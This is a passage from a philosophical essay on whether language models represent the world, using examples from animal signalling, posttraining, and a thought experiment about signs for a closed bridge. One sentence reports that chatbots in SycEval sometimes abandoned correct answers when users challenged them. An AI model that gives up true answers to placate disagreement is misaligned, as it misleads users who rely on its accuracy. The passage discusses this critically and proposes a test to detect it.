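Constancy mechanisms might still contribute to representation as part of a larger system. Adams and Maher cite vervet monkeys, whose adults may punish infants for false alarm calls and reward correct ones, although the evidence for this is uncertain. Similarly, in posttraining, people give lower ratings to answers they believe are false. A model can also revise an answer within a conversation, so it may come closer to this extra requirement than a toad's visual system does. But the chatbots in *SycEval* sometimes gave up correct answers when challenged, which suggests that some revisions are responses to disagreement rather than error. A better test would challenge right and wrong answers equally firmly and check whether the model mostly gives up the wrong ones.

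Garson's broader condition, which he takes from Dretske, requires only that many routes lead to one state and that learning can add new ones, so a system can meet it without constancy. In a language model, "closed", "shut" and "fermé" could all lead to one state without the kind of correction that vision makes for distance.

A model could also add to the list. A user might write, "From now on, 'the kettle is cold' means that the bridge is closed," and later ask what a message about a cold kettle implies for traffic. If the model answers correctly, it has acquired a new sign for the closure, though the sign lasts only while the instruction stays in its context.

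Even so, all these signs carry the message that the bridge is closed, so the model's state could be about that message and not the bridge. A toll record showing no vehicles since noon and a bus passenger's complaint about a long detour would be better additions, because neither mentions a closure.
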